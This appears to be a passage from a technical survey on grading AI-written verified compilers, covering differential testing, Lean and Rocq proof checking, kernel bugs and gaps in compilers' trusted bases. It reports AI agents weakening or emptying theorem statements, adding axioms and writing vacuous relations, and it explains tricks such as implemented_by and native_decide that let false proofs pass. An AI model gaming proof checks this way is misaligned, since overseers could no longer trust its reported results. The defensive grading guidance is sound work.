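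The reference must also describe the same machine as the submitted tool. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) tests virtual machines that produce cryptographic proofs of their computations. Its reference is a RISC-V simulator, which its developers checked with the official tests. The simulator has two memory layouts, and the tester chooses the one that matches the machine, since the wrong layout would cause false alarms. The tester compares only the 32 registers at the end of the run, so it can miss an error that affects only memory.

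### Executable semantics in recent testing

Testers can also apply this method to translators inside other tools. *K-ESBMC* (2026) defines Ladder Diagram, a graphical language for industrial controllers, in K. A verification tool must translate these diagrams into its own intermediate language, and a mistake in the translation could let an unsafe controller pass verification. K-ESBMC runs the diagrams under the K semantics and compares the results with those of the translation. This takes less work than proving the whole translation correct. Machine-checked lemmas about individual constructs supplement the tests.

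Rinard's tests of Axon's processor model, described in the previous section, instead used a real processor as the reference. The model was a set of rules that couldn't be run, so an agent wrote an executable version and proved the two equivalent. Two thirds of the constants in the test programs came from a list that included extreme values and numbers next to powers of two, where errors are more likely. Agents repaired the five defects for $19.19, and the next 4,600 programs all passed. By the 3/n rule, this limits the remaining failure rate to about 65 in 100,000.

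The share of programs that fail can be a poor measure of the number of bugs. When Rinard tested whether Axon could read back the programs it printed, all 13.8 million failed because the printer and the parser handled variable declarations differently. Fixing this revealed three more defects. After those repairs, 18 million new programs passed.

The number of repairs is more informative, particularly if the submitter tuned the compiler to a known set of tests. A compiler that works only on those tests should keep failing in new ways as the grader generates new programs. Axon needed 13 repairs before its certificate checker stopped rejecting optimizations of Csmith-style programs. Rinard takes this as evidence that Axon had isolated defects and had not been fitted to its original benchmarks. Regehr draws a similar conclusion from the 11 fixes to Claude's compiler.

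A grader shouldn't end such a test too early. Axon's testing went three rounds without a rejection before one in the eighth round led to the last repair. Each round had only about 300 programs, so three clean rounds could show only that the rejection rate was below roughly 0.3%. If an agent receives the failing programs to help it repair its compiler, the final grade should come from newly generated programs, because the agent may have fixed only the cases it saw.

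## Checking that a submitted proof proves the intended theorem

In March and April 2026, the research organization Basis had AI agents build a compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly in Lean, with a correctness proof. According to Basis's website, the agents wrote 93,516 lines and left 14 proof holes and 17 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The agents had WasmCert as a reference but wrote their own semantics. Their correctness theorem was vacuous because it depended on a relation that no program satisfied, and one of the axioms assumed what they should have proved.

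A kernel can't object to either mistake, because it checks only that a proof fits its statement. The small stack machine from the earlier sections is enough to reproduce both. Suppose an agent defines when a stack `s` matches an expression `e`:

```
Match(e, s):  s is empty, and the number on top of s is value(e).
```

An empty stack has no top, so Match(e, s) never holds. Any theorem that begins "if Match(e, s), then" is therefore true of every compiler, whatever its conclusion. In a forward simulation, a relation that never holds automatically satisfies the second and third conditions and fails only the first, which requires every initial source state to match some initial target state.

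For the other mistake, the agent could write:

```
axiom compile_ok :  for every e and s,
                    exec(compile(e), s) = value(e) :: s
```

The correctness theorem now has a one-line proof, whatever `compile` does. If the compiler is wrong, the axiom is false, and the agent can use it to prove anything, including 0 = 1.

### Seven ways to miss the intended theorem

| Failure | How it shows | Does a fixed, imported semantics prevent it? |
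|---|---|---|
| Weakened conclusion | The statement differs from the grader's | No |
| Added assumption | The statement differs from the grader's | No |
| Statement reduced to `True` | The statement differs from the grader's | No |
| Condition that nothing satisfies | Nobody can derive an example that meets it | Only if the condition uses no definitions of the submitter's, and the grader has tested it |
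| Altered semantics | The definitions differ from the grader's copy | Yes |
| New axiom | The list of axioms has an extra entry | No |
| Proof hole | The list of axioms has an entry for the hole | No |

Agents described in earlier sections produced the first three. One dropped a bound on fuel, Axon's agent weakened conclusions and added assumptions, and the agents that ported CompCert reduced many statements to `True`.

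A fixed semantics reliably prevents only one of the seven failures. If the grader also fixes the target theorem, comparing the submitted theorem with it catches the first three, and listing the axioms the proof depends on catches the last two. An unsatisfiable condition is harder to catch because it can be in the grader's own theorem. In Basis's experiment, importing WasmCert would have fixed the meaning of the compiled code, but the agents would still have had to define JavaScript and the relation between the two languages.

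### The procedure in order

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the person checking them. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. People often skip the checks that malicious proofs require. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody had yet tested that code systematically.

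For a compiler, the grader should take these steps:

1. Pin the semantics, the proof assistant and the checking tools by version and hash.
2. Keep the target theorem in a file that the submitter can't change.
3. Rebuild the submission from clean sources.
4. List the axioms that the theorem uses.
5. Recheck the proof with an independent checker.
6. Derive real executions to show that the theorem's conditions can be met.
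7. Confirm that deliberately broken compilers fail.
8. Test that ordinary programs compile.

Steps 6 and 7 mainly test the target theorem, so the grader should carry them out before publishing the task and repeat step 6 with the submitted compiler.

### Fixing the semantics and the statement

A submission can contain an edited copy of the semantics under the same version number, so checking the number is not enough. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents a check that avoids this problem, used on an AI-written proof with 175,187 modules. Sutherland compared 8,700 compiled library files with the official copies, byte for byte, and checked that the hash of the exported theorem statements matched one published elsewhere. A grader can do the same with the files of WasmCert or CompCert.

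Reservoir's *lean eval*, a benchmark listed in Lean's package index, shows how to separate the files. The submitter may edit `Submission.lean` and add files in a folder beside it. The theorem statement, the build settings and a short file that connects the statement to the submitted proof belong to the grader. For the task outlined in the section on whole-compiler proofs, the statement file could look like this:

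```
-- the grader writes this definition in full
def Correct (comp : Source.Program → Result Target.Program) : Prop :=
  ∀ p c, comp p = OK c →
    Refines (Target.behaviours c) (Source.behaviours p)

-- the submitter fills in these two
def compile : Source.Program → Result Target.Program := sorry
theorem compile_correct : Correct compile := sorry
```

Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the tool that compares such a file with the submission. The tool checks that the theorem's statement and every definition it uses are the same in both, apart from the definitions the submitter was asked to fill in. It compares the statements as Lean has interpreted them, so a submitter can't cheat by giving a symbol such as `+` a new meaning.

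The submitter has to write the definition of `compile`. Comparator checks the definition's name, type and axioms, but can't check whether it is what the grader wanted. According to Comparator's documentation, every such definition therefore needs an additional check.

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* explains that the SafeVerify tool lets the submitter change the body of any definition that depends on an open one, such as `compile`. `Correct` takes any compiler as an argument, so it doesn't depend on `compile` and the submitter can't change it.

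Even so, a submitter could satisfy this theorem without writing a compiler:

```
compile(p) = OK(c)    for some c whose behaviours refine those of p,
                      if there is one
compile(p) = Error    otherwise
```

Lean accepts this definition because of the axiom of choice, one of its three standard axioms. `Correct compile` follows directly from the definition. Lean requires the label `noncomputable` for such a function, since there is no code to run. The submitter can instead attach the attribute `implemented_by`, which makes Lean run another function in its place. That function could be an ordinary compiler without a proof, so the tests would run that compiler while the theorem would be about the definition above.

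A totality clause makes the trick much harder, because the submitter has to prove that every supported program has a correct translation, but the clause doesn't ensure that the proved function is the one that runs. SafeVerify does not check for `noncomputable`, `implemented_by` or the similar attribute `extern`, so the grader should search the submission's source text for them. The grader can also have the kernel evaluate `compile` on a few small programs and compare the results with the running compiler's output.

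### Rebuilding the project and listing the axioms

Lean runs code from a submission while it builds the proof, and this code could edit the grader's files. Comparator therefore builds the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change. Its guarantee holds only if the grader has never compiled the submission outside the sandbox. The grader should also delete any compiled files that come with the submission, since an attacker can craft them to mislead the tools that read them.

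The command `#print axioms compile_correct` lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is unfinished, perhaps in a lemma from another file. This is easy to miss without the command, because Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even if it relies on an unfinished lemma.

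The other proof assistants have similar tools:

| Proof assistant | To find holes and axioms | To recheck the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | `#print axioms` | `lake comparator --paranoid` |
| Rocq | `Print Assumptions` | `rocqchk` |
| Isabelle | `thm_oracles`, and a search for `axiomatization` | Replay of exported proof terms |
| HOL4 | The tag on each theorem | Export to the OpenTheory format |

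In Rocq, the grader can write a separate file that states the target theorem, proves it by citing the submitted one and then runs `Print Assumptions` to list the assumptions the proof depends on. The list will rarely be empty. CompCert's theorem, for example, depends on axioms about external functions. The grader should therefore save the list for the unmodified project and check whether the submission adds to it. `rocqchk` is less independent than Lean's external checkers because it shares much of its code with Rocq's kernel.

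Isabelle's `thm_oracles` shows holes but not axioms that the submitter added with `axiomatization`, so the grader has to search for those axioms. In HOL4, a hole is called `cheat` and marks the tag of every theorem that depends on it.

### Why one kernel is not enough

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. The kernel bug could also cause Comparator to accept an invalid proof, according to *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026).

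OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove a false statement (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). In one of these cases, nanoda accepted the false proof too. An independent checker is still worthwhile because an attacker needs a flaw in each program, but the grader has to keep all the checkers up to date.

Lean has since added stronger checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a kernel written in Lean that comes with a consistency proof. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof shows that, if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm never accepts a proof of a false statement such as 0 = 1. The proof doesn't cover bugs in Lean's compiler, so Lean also includes con-ron, a Rust version with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. With the `--paranoid` option, Comparator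 runs several kernels on the same submission.

Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026, the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while some less established checkers accepted a few. A grader should consult these results before adding a checker.

Exploits of this kind seem to be rare. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. In several of the projects described here, however, agents weakened or emptied theorem statements without being asked. The grader should still run more kernels, since this takes only machine time, but human attention is better spent on the statement.

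### What native evaluation adds to the trusted base

Some proofs contain a large calculation, for instance over the thousands of bytes in a smart contract. Lean's kernel can evaluate such a calculation step by step, but Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou found that it runs out of stack space on real contracts because it represents byte arrays as lists. Their proofs therefore use `native_decide`, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The kernel therefore never repeats the calculation.

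If a proof uses native evaluation, the grader has to trust Lean's compiler, its runtime system and all replacement code attached with attributes such as `implemented_by`. Carneiro (2025) points out in *ofReduceBool and all that* that this amounts to trusting an unlimited set of extensions to the compiler. For example, a submitter can define a function that returns 0 and attach replacement code that returns 1. The submitter can then prove by ordinary evaluation that the result is 0 and by native evaluation that it is 1, and so prove 0 = 1.

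Lean's library contained such a mismatch. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely large starting position, its definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

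A grader can detect such a proof from its list of axioms. Older versions of Lean listed the same general axioms for all native evaluation, but *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a change that gives each calculation its own axiom. The axiom in the false proof of Fermat's theorem appears as `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The grader can also look up what each axiom asserts.

Forbidding native evaluation is simplest. If a task needs it, the grader should read every axiom that native evaluation adds, confirm that it states the result of a specific calculation, and repeat the calculation with separately written code. Checking the proof with additional kernels doesn't help, because kernels accept axioms without proof. Allowing all axioms whose names fit a pattern is also unsafe, because an attacker can give a malicious axiom a matching name, as Axiom Math's *verify proof* warns.

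Rocq has similar commands, `vm_compute` and `native_compute`. `Print Assumptions` does not report them, so the grader has to search the source for them.

### Testing the theorem itself

All the checks so far depend on the grader's theorem being right, and reading it may not be enough to confirm that. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the encryption software behind the Signal messenger. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics, which is a lot to read without missing a mistake.

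Deriving real executions exposes conditions that nothing can satisfy. For the small language, the grader could first prove that the program has the intended behaviour under the source semantics:

```
print (1 + 2) + print 4   has the behaviour   Terminates([3, 4], 7)
```

The next step is to compile the program, apply the target theorem and derive that the compiled code prints 3 and then 4. This requires proving every condition of the theorem for this program. With a relation like `Match`, the derivation would get stuck immediately, because no stack matches the program. The grader should include at least one program that runs forever and one that goes wrong, since these use different parts of the theorem.

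An executable semantics lets one test many more programs, provided it is proved to agree with the rules in the theorem. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou define Stele both by rules and as an executable program, and prove the two equivalent, so running a test on the executable version also tests the rules used in their proofs.

Broken compilers reveal conclusions that are too weak. The grader writes a few and checks that each violates the intended part of the theorem:

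| Broken compiler | What it should violate |
|---|---|
| Evaluates the right side of a sum first | Refinement |
| Turns endless loops into programs that exit | Refinement |
| Reports an error for every program | Totality clause |
| Makes every program stop and report a lack of memory | Limit on early exits |

The grader should prove that `Correct` is false for each broken compiler, since a failed attempt to prove it true doesn't show that it is false. For the first broken compiler, the program `print 1 + print 2` is a sufficient counterexample. The grader can also ask an agent to look for a useless compiler that satisfies the whole target theorem. If the agent finds one, the theorem needs another clause.

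The last step is to compile ordinary programs. This is necessary even with a totality theorem, because `Supported` may exclude a feature by mistake and the theorem doesn't limit how long the compiler takes. The language's conformance suite is a good place to start. The grader should build the compiler for these tests from the same source files as the proof.

### Moving a semantics to another proof assistant

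If the semantics exists in Rocq and the agent works in Lean, someone has to translate the definitions. The usual safeguard against mistakes is an audit like the one for the Lean port of CompCert, in which people or agents compare each translated definition and theorem statement with the original. They start with the definitions that the others depend on and look for missing rules, extra conditions and arguments in the wrong order. Printing the definitions without custom notation helps, and some of Lean's external checkers can do this. The grader can estimate how much an audit misses by planting a few errors in the translation and counting how many the auditors find.

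Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* replaces most of this comparison with a machine-checked proof. AI agents translated all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook that includes the semantics of a small imperative language. The process has four steps:

1. A program generates, from the Rocq source, a theorem that every correct translation must satisfy.
2. The agent writes the translation in Lean.
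3. An importer converts the Lean version back into Rocq.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the original and the imported version are equivalent.

The grader then checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem and that it uses no unsupported assumptions.

The definition of "equivalent" has to be stricter than usual. In logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so `True` would count as a translation of "this compiler is correct". Theorem Labs also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. A relation between program states must hold for two states in Rocq exactly when its translation holds for the corresponding states in Lean. If an agent left the multiplication rule out of the Lean translation, `2 * 3` would step to `6` in Rocq but have no next step in Lean, so no proof of equivalence would exist.

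The agents translated 1,237 of the statements (97%) without help. Six very difficult statements blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then completed the rest. The equivalence proofs have about 215,000 lines for roughly 6,000 lines of Rocq statements. The agents never succeeded when they attempted more than nine interdependent statements at once, so they worked on one at a time and built on translations they had already proved equivalent.

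This method could replace the audit of a translated semantics if it covered every definition that the target theorem depends on. The grader would still have to trust the importer and an axiom, which is needed because Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal and Rocq normally does not. It is also unclear how well the method works for a full programming language. In the textbook, most statements of 17 lines or more were hard for the agents, and the rules of CompCert C are much longer. For the Lean port of CompCert, an equivalence proof would also have to relate Lean's floating-point library to the one CompCert uses.

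But a grader only needs to check the port's definitions of C and assembly, its memory model, its events and the final theorem statement, because Lean's kernel checks everything else.

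## What a pass leaves unchecked

A proof can pass all of these checks and still cover only some of the steps from source text to running program. CompCert's theorem stops at a data structure that describes assembly code, although the developers write on the CompCert website that the executable code "is proved to behave exactly as specified" by the semantics of the source program.

### From source text to a running process

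Take this program, which should print 7:

```
#include <stdio.h>
struct point { int x, y; };
int main(void) {
  struct point a = { 3, 4 }, b;
  b = a;
  printf("%d\n", b.x + b.y);
  return 0;
}
```

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything that CompCert's users have to trust. By their account, the program goes through these steps:

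| Step | What happens to the example | Covered by a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The contents of `stdio.h` replace the first line | No |
| Parsing | The text becomes a syntax tree | Partly |
| Elaboration | Every expression in the tree gets a type | No |
| Compilation | The tree becomes abstract assembly code, in which `b = a` is a single copy instruction | Yes, by the compiler theorem |
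| Expansion | The copy instruction becomes loads and stores | No |
| Printing | The abstract assembly code becomes text | No |
| Assembling | The text becomes bytes | No |
| Linking | The linker connects the program to the C library's `printf` | No |
| Execution | The operating system loads the file and the processor runs it | No |

None of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé list was in the proved parts. Two were in elaboration, including one that affected programs like this:

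```
char buf[] = {7, 8};
int main(void) {
  char buf[] = {7, 8, 9}, copy[sizeof(buf)];
  return sizeof(copy);
}
```

The inner `buf` has 3 bytes, so the program should return 3. CompCert used the size of the outer `buf` and made `copy` 2 bytes long. The syntax tree already contained this mistake when it reached the proved part of the compiler, so the theorem still held.

Most of the bugs were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions. On four processor families, the code that expands copy instructions incorrectly checked whether two registers were the same, so CompCert produced wrong code without warning. The printer also wrote the operands of some multiply-add instructions in the wrong order. Nobody noticed the error for a long time because CompCert uses those instructions only when a programmer explicitly asks for them.

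A new optimization can make a harmless mistake in the specification dangerous. CompCert's specifications for several processors omitted some registers that a pseudo-instruction overwrites, such as the one that holds a function's return address. This was harmless at the time because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But compilers often skip saving the return address in functions that call no others. If a submitter had added this optimization for ARM or RISC-V, the proof would have succeeded and some functions would have returned to the wrong place. After accepting a new pass, a grader should run tests for every instruction and pseudo-instruction, with different registers and sizes, including those that the old compiler seldom used.

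Linking adds assumptions about code from other compilers. CompCert's semantics doesn't specify what the upper half of a 64-bit register contains when the register holds a 32-bit number. If CompCert's code relies on zeros there and a library leaves arbitrary bits, the program can fail even though each part is correct by its own rules.

CompCert's early theorem also covered only programs compiled as a single file, and version 2.4 had a bug that affected programs compiled from separate files. In one such program, a file set `x` to 1, then wrote 0 to it through a constant pointer defined in another file. The program should have printed 0 for `x + x`, but it printed 2. Researchers found the bug while proving the theorem for separate compilation.

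Some of these steps can be checked or proved. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert for reactor protection systems. Framatome's generated C code copies many small structures, so the unproved expansion of copy instructions mattered a great deal. A new proved pass now splits each copy into pieces that the processor can move in one step, so only a simple one-to-one translation remains unproved. The paper also mentions Valex, which compares the linked executable with CompCert's internal assembly code. An earlier nuclear project used it to catch errors introduced by the assembler and linker.

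### The compiler is a program too

A proof about a compiler written in Lean treats the compiler as a mathematical function. To run the compiler, the user also needs Lean's own compiler and Lean's runtime, which is the C and C++ code that handles memory and files for every Lean program.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of this runtime that used lean-zip, a compression library that ten agents had written and proved correct. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A Claude agent fuzzed the library, running it on automatically generated inputs. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the library's Lean code.

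The agent did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To create an array of `n` bytes, Lean reserved `n + 24` bytes, calculating the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. For `n = 2^64 − 1`, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and a file read could write far past the end of them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean up to that time. The agent also crashed the library's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorems, using a file with a declared content size of several exabytes.

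A submitted compiler that reads source files through Lean's runtime depends on the same code. The grader should fuzz the compiler's parser and run the compiler in a sandbox with a memory limit.

### Proving the finished executable safe

SafeJIT, the JavaScript engine described in the first section, avoids most of these steps because its theorem is about the finished executable. Agents guided by Ebner wrote the engine and its proofs in four weeks. In words, the theorem is:

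```
For every command line and every set of files,
  if Linux starts the executable, then in every state it reaches,
  it has exited or can take another step.
```

The model of the process has no next step for a state in which a real process would crash, for example because it executes an illegal instruction or reads memory it has no access to. The proof follows the executable's bytes one instruction at a time, using the official model of RISC-V and an independent model of x86-64. Nobody has to trust GCC, the assembler or the linker, because the proof would fail if any of them had introduced a crash into those bytes.

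The engine also generates machine code while it runs, so the proof has to cover all the code it could generate. Ebner concludes that proofs about executables don't make compiler proofs unnecessary, because some executables contain compilers.

The theorem allows SafeJIT to give wrong answers, loop forever or write to the wrong object in memory that it may legitimately change. For evidence that the answers are right, Ebner compared the engine's output with that of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system, on eleven test programs. The two guarantees compare as follows:

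| | CompCert's theorem | SafeJIT's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every successful compilation | One engine, as two executables |
| Right answers | Yes, if the C program can't go wrong | No |
| No crashes | Only if the C program can't go wrong and has enough memory | For every input |
| Source semantics to trust | CompCert C | None |
| Machine model to trust | Abstract assembly code | A processor and parts of Linux |
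| Assembler and linker | Trusted | Not trusted |

For a JavaScript engine in a web browser, SafeJIT's guarantee addresses the greater danger, since attackers choose the programs and use memory errors to take control. But the guarantee can't replace a semantics for grading whether an engine implements JavaScript. CakeML shows that one theorem can cover both right answers and machine code, but this requires a semantics of the source language and a compiler proved correct.

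### Mistakes and missing facts in a semantics

Both kinds of theorem depend on definitions that may be wrong. The consequences for a compiler theorem depend on where the mistake is:

| Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Missing source rule | The compiler may do anything with programs that need the rule. |
| Wrong source rule | A correct compiler fails, and one with the same mistake passes. |
| Missing target rule | A correct compiler fails if it uses the instruction. |
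| Wrong target rule | A compiler can pass although its code misbehaves on the real machine. |

Submitters will complain about a missing target rule because it makes their proofs impossible, but they have no reason to notice a missing source rule, which makes their proofs easier.

Monniaux and Boulmé describe a wrong target rule in a version of CompCert for the Kalray KVX processor. The processor has a load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. In the semantics, this instruction returned 0 for any address outside CompCert's memory blocks. The real processor returns 0 only if the address is outside the much larger pages that the operating system has assigned to the program, so it can return whatever is stored just past the end of a block. An optimization proved correct against the semantics could have relied on the 0, so the developers changed the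 result in the semantics to "undefined".

Running a conformance suite on an executable semantics is a good way to find wrong results for ordinary instructions, such as WasmCert's errors with shifts. It is less likely to reveal a wrong assumption about the surroundings of a program. In SafeJIT's case, Ebner asked an agent built on a different language model to look for unrealistic assumptions in the process model. Within minutes it found two:

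- The model ignored the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of recent instructions. After writing new machine code, a program has to ask Linux to refresh this cache. SafeJIT didn't check whether the request had succeeded, so it could have run old instructions.
- The model placed all memory at low addresses. SafeJIT stores pointers in 48 bits, but Linux can use longer addresses on some RISC-V processors. The engine would have cut them short and accessed the wrong memory.

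A second definition by other people can also reveal such assumptions, but only if someone compares the two. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the seL4 operating-system kernel, on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would not complete its chain of proofs. The kernel's proofs use a definition of C written in Isabelle, and nobody can be certain that CompCert is based on the same assumptions about C. Heiser prefers to check GCC's output for the kernel by translation validation.

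A definition can also be right about everything it covers and still lack a necessary fact. Axon's processor model, for example, doesn't mention that Apple's system software reserves register x18. Rinard's agent later added a check that keeps the compiler from using x18, or x16 and x17, which the linker needs. A grader can put this fact into the target theorem:

```
If compile(p) = OK(c), then no instruction in c
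uses x16, x17 or x18.
```

Operating system conventions are a good source of such clauses, since processor models usually leave them out. Monniaux and Boulmé think the most important way to increase trust in CompCert is to test the assembly semantics and these conventions on the real platform.

### Old grades after a correction

When someone corrects a definition, every proof that used the old version needs checking again. Corrections to Axon and SafeJIT had quite different effects:

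| Correction | Existing proof | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Axon: shifts by more than 63 places | Still worked | No change to the compiler's proved code |
| Axon: comparisons of floating-point numbers | 24 lines needed rewriting | The assembly printer changed |
| SafeJIT: instruction cache | Failed | The engine now checks that the refresh succeeded |
| SafeJIT: long addresses | Failed | The engine now refuses memory at such addresses |

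Rinard's agent repaired the floating-point comparisons and the proofs in 36 minutes for $6.71. None of Axon's main theorem statements changed. In SafeJIT, however, the failed proofs revealed real bugs in a program that had already passed.

If a correction to the semantics breaks a compiler's proof, the proof may need only a small repair, or the compiler may not have deserved its pass. The grader should record the version of the semantics with every grade, keep the submission, and rerun the proof after each correction. If the proof fails, the submitter or an agent can try to repair it without changing the compiler. A counterexample under the new semantics would show that the compiler is wrong. The submitter met the task as it stood, so issuing a new grade is fairer than changing the old one.

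Other kinds of evidence are easier to update when the language's definition changes. For a compiler graded by tests, the grader only has to repeat the tests for which the old and new definitions give different results. For per-run checks, someone has to update the checker and its proof, then rerun the checker on the saved outputs.

### Speed and memory

A compiler's correctness theorem doesn't require the compiled code to be fast. At Framatome, CompCert correctly compiled the functions that copy input signals, but they were slow. A new treatment of copies made them 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the variables in the generated C code let the compiler merge more copies, which raised the average speedup to 1.90.

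The theorem also doesn't require every optimization to have an effect. Jones (2026), in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, reports that common subexpression elimination does nothing in Claude's C compiler, although it should compute a repeated expression such as `a * b` only once. A grader can find such failures by compiling a small program for each optimization and inspecting the compiled code.

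Compilation time needs a separate limit. While Rinard was developing Axon, the certificate check for one loop optimization was so slow that the compiler seemed to hang. The agent fixed this by replacing lists with faster data structures, and a later change made the slowest compilations five times faster.

Memory is harder to deal with, because the semantics may contain unrealistic assumptions about it. CakeML lets a compiled program stop early when memory runs out. CompCert assumes that `malloc`, the C function that requests memory, always succeeds. Many programs check whether it did:

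```
int *p = malloc(size);
if (p == NULL) return 1;
```

Under CompCert's assumption, the condition is never true, so an optimization proved correct could delete the second line. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimization in CompCert that does this. But an agent asked to make programs faster might find one, so the grader should include tests in which `malloc` fails.

### Timing leaks and threads

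Some programs have to keep their running time independent of secret data. This code compares a 16-byte key with a guess:

```
int diff = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++) diff |= key[i] ^ guess[i];
return diff == 0;
```

The loop always examines all 16 bytes. Once `diff` is nonzero, it can never become 0 again, so a compiler could exit the loop at the first wrong byte without changing the result. An attacker who measures the running time could then guess the key one byte at a time. The theorem allows this optimization because running time isn't part of the observable behaviour. SafeJIT's theorem doesn't cover timing leaks either.

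Programs with several threads have a similar problem if the semantics describes only one. Suppose `ready` is 0 and a thread waits for another thread to change it:

```
while (!ready) { }
```

A program may loop until another thread sets the variable `ready`. In a single-threaded semantics, nothing can change `ready` during the loop, so the compiler may produce code that reads it once and then loops forever. A grader who needs to check programs with threads has to choose a semantics that includes them, since tests can miss errors that depend on the exact timing of two threads.

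### Invalid programs

The C standard requires compilers to report certain errors, such as adding two structures, but CompCert's theorem covers only compilations that succeed. In CompCert C, a program that adds two structures goes wrong when it reaches the addition, and the theorem then doesn't constrain what the compiled code does. A compiler that accepts such programs without a warning can therefore satisfy the theorem.

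Jones found that Claude's C compiler is poor at detecting errors. It accepts arithmetic on structures and repeated declarations of the same name in one scope. According to the parser's notes, there is no type checking during parsing, and Jones comments that "no type checking would be more accurate". He suspects the training data is responsible, because published C code has usually been compiled already and contains few such errors.

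Jones points to a free collection of tests for the 80 parts of the C standard that define these errors. A grader should pair each invalid program with a valid one that differs as little as possible, because otherwise a compiler that rejects everything would get full marks. Someone still needs to read the error messages, or at least check that each one names the right line.
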